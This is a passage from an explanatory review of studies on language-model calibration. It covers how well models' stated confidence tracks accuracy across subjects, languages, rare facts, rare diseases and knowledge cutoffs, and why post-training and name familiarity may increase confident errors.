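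The grouping of subjects is also poorly supported. Across models, the informativeness of confidence was no more closely correlated between two subjects in the same group, such as physics and chemistry, than between subjects in different groups. The average correlation was 0.173 in both cases. When Cacioli ranked individual subjects instead of groups, the applied ones were not significantly ahead of the formal and scientific ones (p = 0.18). The lead of applied subjects is therefore a solid result about these 1,500 questions, but weaker evidence about applied knowledge in general.

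How models are asked about their confidence also matters. Twenty of the models had taken another test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. How well they separated correct from incorrect answers on that test had no correlation with their AUROC on MMLU.

In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had an AUROC of only 0.530 because of a software error. The paper presented the low score as a distinct kind of failure, but the program that extracted confidences from the replies had failed to extract one from 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and had recorded 50 for each. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.800.

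The size of the error is easy to reconstruct. The program supplied the number for about 65% of answers, right and wrong alike. Suppose every real confidence was above 50. A pair of real values then scores 0.8 on average and a pair of supplied values ties at 0.5. A mixed pair scores 1 if the right answer has the real value and 0 if the wrong one does. The expected AUROC is

$$0.35^2 \times 0.8 + 0.65^2 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.65 \times 1 \approx 0.54$$

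which is almost exactly what the first version reported. The 518 remaining answers are not a random sample, so the model's results by subject are still uninterpretable.

### Better monitoring or fewer errors

Discrimination has improved between several generations of models, but a higher AUROC doesn't always mean that a model has become better at recognising its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 80 right at 95% confidence, 10 wrong at 95% and 10 wrong at 60%. Its AUROC is 0.75, because half the errors have the same confidence as the right answers and half have lower confidence.

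Its successor could reach a perfect AUROC of 1 by lowering its confidence in the ten confident errors to 60%, which Cacioli calls a monitoring gain. The successor could also reach 1 by learning the answers to those ten questions, without changing any of its confidence levels. This is error removal, and it gives no reason to expect the model to report low confidence the next time it is wrong.

To tell the two apart, Cacioli took the questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence and checked what the newer model did with them:

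| Older and newer model | AUROC | Confident errors of the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where still wrong, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 0.716 to 0.734 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
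| DeepSeek V3.2, R1 | 0.734 to 0.769 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

Gemma made the largest gain, almost entirely by removing errors. On 32 questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, its average confidence was 91%. Claude Opus 4.7 was 72% confident on the 31 questions that it got wrong and Opus 4.1 got right, and this lower confidence would have given a user more warning.

Some drop in confidence is expected by chance, because the method selects questions on which the older model was unusually confident. But the other pairs of models changed by less than 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the 7.9-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5. Its confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the questions that it got right and the older model got wrong. Opus 4.5 seems to have become better at recognising hard questions, without being able to tell which of its answers to them were wrong.

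### Recall across six fields

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Every question asks for a short, exact fact, so the task stays the same while the subject varies. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case, and another asks which version of the software library NumPy introduced a minor feature. The software questions therefore test memory for facts about programming rather than the ability to program.

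Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. A grading model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each, the two main measures are

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so by the earlier rule for abstention a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

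At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from published sources, then filtered them for difficulty by testing them on leading models. Because the questions were selected, like the trivia in the human studies, the low scores don't mean that models are usually wrong about law or health. The selection may also have been stricter in some domains than in others.

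The rankings changed with the domain. Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. These rankings can help someone choose a model for legal work, but they are weak evidence about confidence, because a model can lead in law by knowing more law or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong. The published chart also rescales the scores within each domain, from the best model to the worst, so it can show which model is strongest in law but not whether models in general do worse in law than in health.

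### Low hallucination rates and abstention

Scores have risen a lot since then. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and drops questions that had become too easy. The figures below are for the start of November 2026 and come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Those marked "about" are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas.

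| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same index for opposite reasons. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than any other model and guessed on most of the rest. Argon gave a full answer to only about half the questions and was almost never wrong.

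A low hallucination rate may only show that a model often declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because it declined none of the 40 questions it got wrong. If it instead declines 50 questions at random, it gets 30 right and 20 wrong, and its hallucination rate drops to 20 out of 70, or 29%, although it is no better at identifying which questions it can answer. The index does get worse in this case, falling from 20 to 10. But for a model that is wrong more often than right, declining at random improves the index too.

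About 96% of Argon's full answers were right, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. A model that declined at random could only match that if it could correctly answer 96% of all the questions, so Argon was not declining at random. But on the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50% right, 5 points fewer than the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Either Argon can recall fewer facts or it declined some questions that it could have answered.

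These scores don't show which model has better self-knowledge, because each model appears at only one level of caution and the prompt doesn't state the penalty for an error. Fable 5.1 might be just as accurate as Argon if it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Comparing their self-knowledge would require a stated confidence for every answer, or repeated runs with different penalties.

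### Translated and local questions

Kale's study comes closest to treating a domain as a region of the training data. It used Marathi, a language spoken mainly in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Kale first translated the English trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi, which changes the language but not the knowledge required. Then three native speakers wrote 201 new questions from Marathi news reports about local events, all reported before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

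| ECE | GPT-5.4, before answering | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Translation barely affected GPT-5.4's calibration and had a modest effect on Claude's. Both models were much worse calibrated on the local questions. On these questions, confidence given after the answer was much better calibrated than confidence given before it, although the order had made no difference on English trivia. Perhaps the models' limited knowledge affected their confidence only once they had tried to answer.

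Kale concedes that the gap can't be attributed to local knowledge alone, because the two sets differ in other ways. One consists of quiz questions and the other of news items, and native speakers graded the local answers by hand, with partial credit. Some of the local questions may also be flawed. For example, Solapur is the accepted answer to a question about which city the politician Bachchu Kadu was visiting in 2023, but as a party leader he presumably visited many cities that year.

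A bigger problem is that Kale doesn't report how many local questions the models got right. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 23 points higher on the local questions than on English trivia. A 23-point drop in accuracy would produce that gap if the model was overconfident throughout and its average confidence stayed the same. Discrimination changed less. After answering, GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.606 on English trivia and 0.579 on the local questions, a difference well within the noise, while Claude's fell from 0.703 to 0.616.

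Translation may matter more when models express confidence in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 answer MMLU questions in five languages and include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain". When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Lower accuracy in Mandarin (76% against 81%) explains part of the gap. Some of the rest is probably because GPT-4o used strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, which was too often in Mandarin to single out the answers most likely to be correct. In Japanese, most of its phrases were weak, but Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual speakers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, which reduces the protection that hedging gives.

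### How far difficulty explains the differences

Difficulty explains little of the variation in discrimination, since applied subjects were the hardest group in MMLU and had the most informative confidence. It could still explain much of the variation in calibration. A model with the average accuracy of the 33 models and an average confidence of 90% in every group would be 7 points overconfident in applied subjects and 2 points underconfident in the humanities. Applied subjects would then have the worst overconfidence despite having the best discrimination, only because their questions are harder. Cacioli has released every answer and its confidence, so other researchers could check whether this happens.

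The difficulty of the questions can't explain why some models guess more readily than others. Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that, on the same questions, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% right, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Training or design must have made GPT-5 more likely to answer when it didn't have the right answer.

Difficulty could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of the gap on the Marathi questions. To separate difficulty from poor coverage in the training text, researchers would need to run the equal-accuracy test, using local and widely known facts that the same model gets right equally often.

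## Why models are overconfident about obscure facts

A model is overconfident about an obscure fact when it doesn't learn the fact and its confidence doesn't fall to match. Researchers can explain fairly well why models don't learn obscure facts. The models' excess confidence is more puzzling, since a model can be perfectly calibrated about facts it doesn't know.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

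Each time a fact appears in the training text, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that fact more probable. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that the expected adjustment is proportional to the fact's frequency. A fact mentioned once gets about a thousandth of the reinforcement of a fact mentioned a thousand times, and training on other text can then overwrite it.

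A model can also reduce its loss on a rare fact by learning what such facts usually look like, without learning the fact itself. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France. A model that has learned nothing about this person can still predict that they were a peasant, and will probably be right. Such guesses affect confidence as well as accuracy because they have the same form and fluency as real answers.

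Rare names are also harder for models because they are split into several tokens, which the model has to learn to treat as one name. Even when a model has stored the right answer, it may be unable to give it, because many systems choose each token at random from only the most probable candidates, and the first token of a rare name may not be among them.

### The single-occurrence bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models must make errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one with pretraining but no post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

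Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random and a model is trained on the other 999, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't contain the missing birthday and the model can only guess among 365 dates. The statistician I. J. Good published this way of estimating unseen cases in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

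The model could memorise all 200 facts that it saw once and still fail on about 20% of new questions, because the number of facts it saw once indicates how many it never saw. The facts it gets wrong are therefore not necessarily the ones with a single mention.

For a large training set, the bound is approximately

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \delta$$

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the training data, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, which minimising the cross-entropy loss brings close to zero.

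The proof needs several premises:

1. The facts are arbitrary, so nothing else in the text helps to predict them. Birthdays fit well. A town's population fits less well, because a model can estimate it from other details.
2. The questions come from the same distribution as the training text. A test that asks only about famous people will produce fewer errors.
3. The training statements are true, and there is only one way to write each fact.
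4. The model is calibrated in the weak sense that δ is small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ, because people seldom write that in the training text.

The bound predicts wrong answers but not overconfidence. A base model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates meets the calibration premise and isn't overconfident, even though its guesses are nearly always wrong. But a model states its confidence in text, so even one with accurate token probabilities could write "I am 95% sure" after a guess because people often write that after similar answers.

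### Confident errors after post-training

Base models seem to give low token probabilities to most of their wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people, places and works of widely varying popularity. They measured confidence by token probabilities, adjusted for the answer's length, and counted an error as confident at 95% or above.

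Confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, but the post-trained models also gave more correct answers with high confidence. The share of confident answers that were right is therefore a fairer comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that were right, base | Confident answers that were right, post-trained |
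|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

A base model that was at least 95% confident was nearly always right. After post-training, up to a quarter of such answers were wrong.

The exact multiples are unreliable because a second breakdown in the same paper contradicts them. In that breakdown, Qwen3-8B makes 924 confident errors instead of 1,768, and post-training raises Mistral-7B's accuracy instead of lowering it. But confident errors rise steeply in both breakdowns for every model they share.

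Huang and colleagues also followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of an openly documented post-training process. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

They blame the training on pairs in particular, which used a method called direct preference optimisation. If Δ measures how far the model has moved towards the better answer and away from the worse one, the loss is −ln σ(βΔ), where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the loss is

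$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite Δ, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, even when the model has no knowledge that favours either answer.

That can only be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning on examples had already quadrupled the confident errors before the model saw any pairs. The slope also approaches zero as the gap widens, so the pressure to widen it further fades. When the researchers capped the gap for Mistral-7B, confident errors fell by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data, compared with 35% after eight passes. An unlimited gap therefore seems to matter mainly when training lasts much longer than one pass.

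Asking a post-trained model the same question repeatedly wouldn't expose most of its confident errors. When the researchers sampled again after a confident error, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases. Disagreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51, almost chance, after post-training.

### Recognising a name without having the fact

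Post-training raises a model's confidence in general, so it doesn't explain why overconfidence is worse for obscure facts. One explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that a model's confidence depends more on whether the name in the question is familiar than on whether the model has learned the answer.

The best evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used the names of films, cities, songs and players, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded to known names and others to unknown names, across all four categories.

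When the researchers then artificially strengthened an "unknown" feature, the chat model declined questions about names it knew. Strengthening a "known" feature made it stop declining questions about unfamiliar names and make up answers instead. They had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training uses a recognition mechanism that pretraining already produced.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

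In another of Anthropic's examples, this went wrong without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known one that he didn't write. Presumably it recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default refusal, but couldn't recall any of his papers.

These experiments show that recognition can cause a model to answer. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because the researchers measured whether the model answered or declined, not what probability it gave. In Ferrando and colleagues' study, the known names were also the ones the model had facts about, so the features might respond to stored facts as well as to the name. The steering experiments help here, since strengthening a feature made the model answer without giving it any new knowledge.

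Huang and colleagues used a different method on Mistral-7B, reading off the model's leading candidate for the next token at each layer. For both right and wrong answers, the leading candidate was barely ahead of the runner-up until the last 15% of the layers, when the gap grew large. They conclude that the earlier layers contain no sign that a confident answer is wrong. But they had selected answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, so right and wrong answers were certain to look alike at the end. They also didn't examine features for familiar names.

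The familiarity hypothesis predicts that overconfidence is greatest for subjects that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to know well. A completely unfamiliar name should make the model more cautious. The argument from difficulty, on its own, predicts instead that overconfidence is greatest for the most obscure subjects, where accuracy is lowest.

Results on PopQA give some support to the second prediction. Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, not for the least popular subjects. But that range is so wide that it includes both fairly well-known subjects and ones that hardly anyone has heard of.

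### Recommending toys

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested four models' confidence in their recommendations. Each model received a user's last 30 films, toys or local businesses, recommended ten more, and rated its confidence in each from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as correct if the item was in the catalogue that the user's history came from.

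Between 97% and 99% of the recommended films were in the catalogue, but only 39% to 51% of the toys were. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86%, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

Ravikumar then split the users by the popularity of the next item each had chosen, which the models didn't see. For toys, 52.1% of Mistral Large's recommendations were in the catalogue for users who chose popular items, compared with 28.2% for users who chose less popular ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the shares were 50.0% and 40.0%. Each model's confidence was almost the same for both groups.

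This result is only loosely about rare facts, because Ravikumar grouped the results by users' tastes, not by the popularity of the recommended toys. The models also weren't given the catalogue, so a real toy that wasn't in it counted as an error. Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how well an item suited the user, not how likely it was to be in the catalogue. If so, there was no reason for their confidence to fall. Consistent with this, removing the lowest-confidence recommendations changed the error rate by at most 1.65 points.

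### Diagnosing rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 records of real patients. Each model saw a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and named up to five possible diseases, with a confidence for each. The researchers compared ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, with less rare ones.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's leading diagnosis was right for 40.6% of patients with less rare diseases and 4.3% of those with ultra-rare ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.42 for the less rare diseases and 0.73 for the ultra-rare ones. None of the eight small open-weight models in the main comparison got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases right. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 22.4% right with extended reasoning.

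A few well-known diseases exaggerate the drop in accuracy. More than a third of the less rare cases were neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that textbooks cover well. When Jiang and colleagues weighted every disease equally, the small models' accuracy on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. A disease's prevalence is also an imperfect guide to how often it appears in training text.

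The stated confidence of the larger small models was far too high, but it still helped to identify their right answers. On ultra-rare cases it had an AUROC of 0.905 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 0.777 for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0.571 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.509 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even an AUROC of 0.905 is of little practical use when so few answers are right. If a model gets a share p of all cases right and answers only its most confident share c, then

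$$\text{accuracy on answered cases} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

If a model's accuracy over all cases (p) is 4.3% and it answers only a tenth of them, at most 43% of those answers can be right, even if it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

Token probabilities failed differently. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, their AUROC was 0.79 on less rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, which is worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. On ultra-rare diseases, the model tended to assign higher probabilities to its wrong diagnoses than to its correct ones. This result comes from one model with only about 40 correct ultra-rare diagnoses, although the confidence interval was entirely below 0.5.

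### Common and rare answers in PopQA

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt alone can make a model decline the questions it would get wrong. They ask the model to state its confidence, tell it the payoff for each outcome, and give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. After declining, the model still has to give its best guess, so the researchers can check whether it was right to decline.

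The study ranked PopQA questions by the Wikipedia page views of their answers and compared the top third with the bottom third. Under a simpler prompt with no reward for declining, GPT-5 mini's accuracy, counting its best guesses, fell from 59.7% on common facts to 30.1% on rare ones, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.073 to 0.201. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 21.3%, and its ECE rose from 0.264 to 0.479.

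The full prompt made both models more selective. The error rate of GPT-5 mini's answers about rare facts fell from 65% to 53%. Under the announced payoffs, however, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so GPT-5 mini would still have scored much better by declining every question about rare facts.

GPT-4o mini was better at choosing which questions to decline when the facts were rare. It declined 72% of the rare-fact questions it would have got wrong and answered 85% of those it got right, compared with 58% and 81% for common facts. Like Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it could partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, even though its confidence was much too high.

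The models didn't consistently choose the option with the higher expected score. When the prompt left out the principles, raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 points barely changed GPT-5 mini's error rate. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 points reduced the error rate from 42% to 29%, but a right answer earned only 1 point, so the model would have scored highest by always declining.

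### Rare subjects and rare answers

An obscure fact can have an obscure subject, an obscure answer or both. For example, a little-known singer may have been born in Paris, while a famous physicist's first teacher may be someone few people would recognise. The familiarity hypothesis concerns the name in the question, but Zong and colleagues grouped questions by the popularity of the right answer, and Jiang and colleagues grouped patients by the disease they turned out to have.

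Grouping cases by the right answer can make a perfectly calibrated judge look overconfident. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same symptoms, and 900 of them have a common disease and 100 a rare one. A doctor who can't tell them apart should diagnose the common disease in every patient with 90% confidence, and will be right 90% of the time. But among the 100 patients with the rare disease, the doctor is 90% confident and always wrong. Among the other 900, the doctor is 10 points underconfident.

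This probably inflated the overconfidence on ultra-rare diseases, which made up almost half of the sample, a far larger share than in an ordinary clinic. It can't explain all of the overconfidence, because Qwen2.5-VL-32B was also badly calibrated on the less rare diseases.

The same effect could explain why the token probabilities had an AUROC below 0.5. A model is likely to give high probability to the name of a disease that appeared often in its training data. If the patient has an ultra-rare disease, a common disease is always the wrong answer, so high probability is a sign of error. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A doctor couldn't use the reversal, because nobody knows in advance which patients have an ultra-rare disease.

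Grouping questions by the popularity of their subject avoids the problem, because the model receives the subject before it answers. Huang and colleagues grouped PopQA questions this way, so their results test familiarity better than the other two comparisons do, even though those two cover wide ranges of popularity.

### Popular wrong answers

Models may also choose a wrong answer because it is well known. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions they built, keeping the right answer the same while varying the popularity of the three wrong options. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici.

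The models' confidence was between 54% and 59% whether they chose an obscure or a famous option. Accuracy was 45% when the chosen option was obscure and 3% when it was famous. The test's design produces much of this apparent overconfidence about famous names. In two of the six versions, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. In the source questions, only 4% to 10% of right answers were in the most popular group. A model that picked at random would also rarely be right when it picked a famous option.

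A better test is whether accuracy falls when the wrong options become more famous. On one of the four question sets, accuracy mostly didn't fall for the open models that Abdallah and colleagues report in detail. Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with the three most popular ones, and Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.3% to 33.6%. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. But accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points when one very famous wrong option appeared beside two moderately popular ones.

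More capable models lost more accuracy when the wrong options were the most popular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. So some models do seem more likely to choose a wrong answer when it is famous, but the effect is much smaller than the drop from 45% to 3% suggests. The comparison doesn't show whether these two models became overconfident, because the paper reports only their choices, not their confidence.

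### What difficulty alone can explain

If a model's confidence stays the same as facts get rarer, its overconfidence rises by as much as its accuracy falls. A larger rise would mean that the model is more confident about rare facts than about common ones. The table compares the two changes, using ECE as an approximate measure of overconfidence.

| Model and task | Accuracy, common to rare | Fall in accuracy, in points | Rise in ECE, in points |
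|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, toys | 52.1% to 28.2% | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, toys | 50.0% to 40.0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, diseases | 40.6% to 4.3% | 36.3 | 31 |
| GPT-4o mini, PopQA | 54.0% to 21.3% | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 59.7% to 30.1% | 29.6 | 12.8 |

ECE never rose much more than accuracy fell. For the toys, the two changes are almost equal, as they should be if confidence didn't change. The figures for the diseases are rougher because the researchers used a looser definition of a right answer when they calculated ECE.

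On PopQA, the models' confidence fell for rare facts, but not by enough. Assuming all the error was overconfidence, GPT-4o mini's average confidence dropped from about 80% to 69%, and GPT-5 mini's from about 67% to 50%. GPT-4o mini's sensitivity ratio was therefore 0.34, close to that of the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's test, and GPT-5 mini's was 0.57, close to that of the experts.

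Difficulty alone is therefore enough to explain these five results. The results don't rule out an additional effect of rarity, because the common and rare questions always differed in accuracy too. Models can also be overconfident about facts that aren't obscure. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested models on facts that were likely to appear in training text, and most of the models were still overconfident.

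Question difficulty alone doesn't explain the effect of post-training, because the base and post-trained models answered the same questions. In Huang and colleagues' main results, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 8 points after post-training, but its ECE rose by 36. The steering experiments also held the question fixed and changed only the model's recognition of the name. They are the strongest evidence for the familiarity hypothesis, although they don't show how much recognition contributes to overconfidence in ordinary use.

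None of these studies compared obscure details about famous people with basic facts about little-known people while holding accuracy equal. Such a comparison would measure that contribution more directly.

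## Recent events and the knowledge cutoff

Recent events are like obscure facts in that a model's training text contains little or nothing about them. But facts the model learned well can also become false over time. If a model can correctly name every state governor as of the date its training text ends, some of those answers will be wrong a year later, and nothing in the model marks which ones.

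### Unchanged, changed and unseen facts

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked models to name who held various posts in various years. One of the models was Llama 2 7B, whose training data ended in September 2022. It correctly answered that Mark Carney ran the Bank of England in 2014. For the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, it named Tom Wolf, who was governor when the training data ended but left office in January 2023.

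Other questions concern events that are missing from the model's training text. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Llama 2's training text contains no answer, current or outdated.

A model might notice that it has no memory of an event after its cutoff, such as a shooting. When a fact has changed, the model lacks this cue because it recalls the old answer as easily as before. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models on 3,511 questions and tried to detect the changed facts with existing measures of uncertainty and truthfulness, including token probabilities and agreement between samples. The AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.57, about chance.

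A probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations to recognise changed facts, did much better, at 0.83 to 0.95. The test used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, so the probe couldn't succeed just by relying on the year in the question. A model whose data ended in 2022 has no information about who resigned in 2023, so the probe presumably detects what makes a fact likely to change. The questions covered heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and coaches lose their jobs more often than companies change hands.

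A calibrated model would need to make the same distinction. Suppose the holder of a post has a constant chance λ per year of leaving it. A model that knows who held the post when its knowledge ended, t years ago, should give that name a confidence of

$$p = e^{-\lambda t}$$

If coaches last two years on average, λ is 0.5, and confidence should fall to 61% after one year and 22% after three. For a post that people hold for eight years on average, the figures are 88% and 69%. To work out t, the model needs to know its knowledge cutoff and today's date.

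A model also needs to detect when the answer to a question depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model relied on older, less protective US limits and showed no sign of uncertainty, although the European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024.

### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

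An event shortly before the cutoff is rare in the training text, however famous it later becomes, because people keep writing about events for years. If 100 new documents mention an event every month, training text that ends five years after the event contains 6,000 of them, while text that ends one month after it contains 100. Real coverage is heaviest in the first weeks, but court judgments, encyclopaedia articles and books keep adding to it. A model therefore recalls events shortly before the cutoff poorly, as it does other rare facts.

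In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often phrases such as "In 2008" appeared in samples of the training text of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text runs to December 2023, but the most frequent year in these phrases was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure when a model's knowledge really ends. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version; perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

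The RedPajama model had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, although its developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in its training text were versions from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced this to new web crawls, which collect many old pages, and to deduplication software, which misses copies with small differences. Models trained on a dataset called the Pile, whose makers had deliberately repeated the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, had an effective cutoff of that month. When developers removed the repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

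The problem also affected later models. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023, and got an estimated cutoff of May 2019.

Old versions matter most for facts that have changed, because the outdated answer can appear more often in the training data than the new one, even when the change came before the cutoff. This may explain why Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left in December 2020, almost two years before the model's training data ended.

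### Inferring two dates

Unless a developer tells a model its cutoff and today's date, the model has to infer both from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested what models infer by giving them openings such as "In 1960 there" and checking which verb they gave the highest probability. "Was" implies that the year is in the past, while "is" or "will" implies that it isn't. Across 13 base models, the year in which the preference switched was on average only 10 months away from the end of the training data. Base models therefore contain fairly good information about their own cutoffs.

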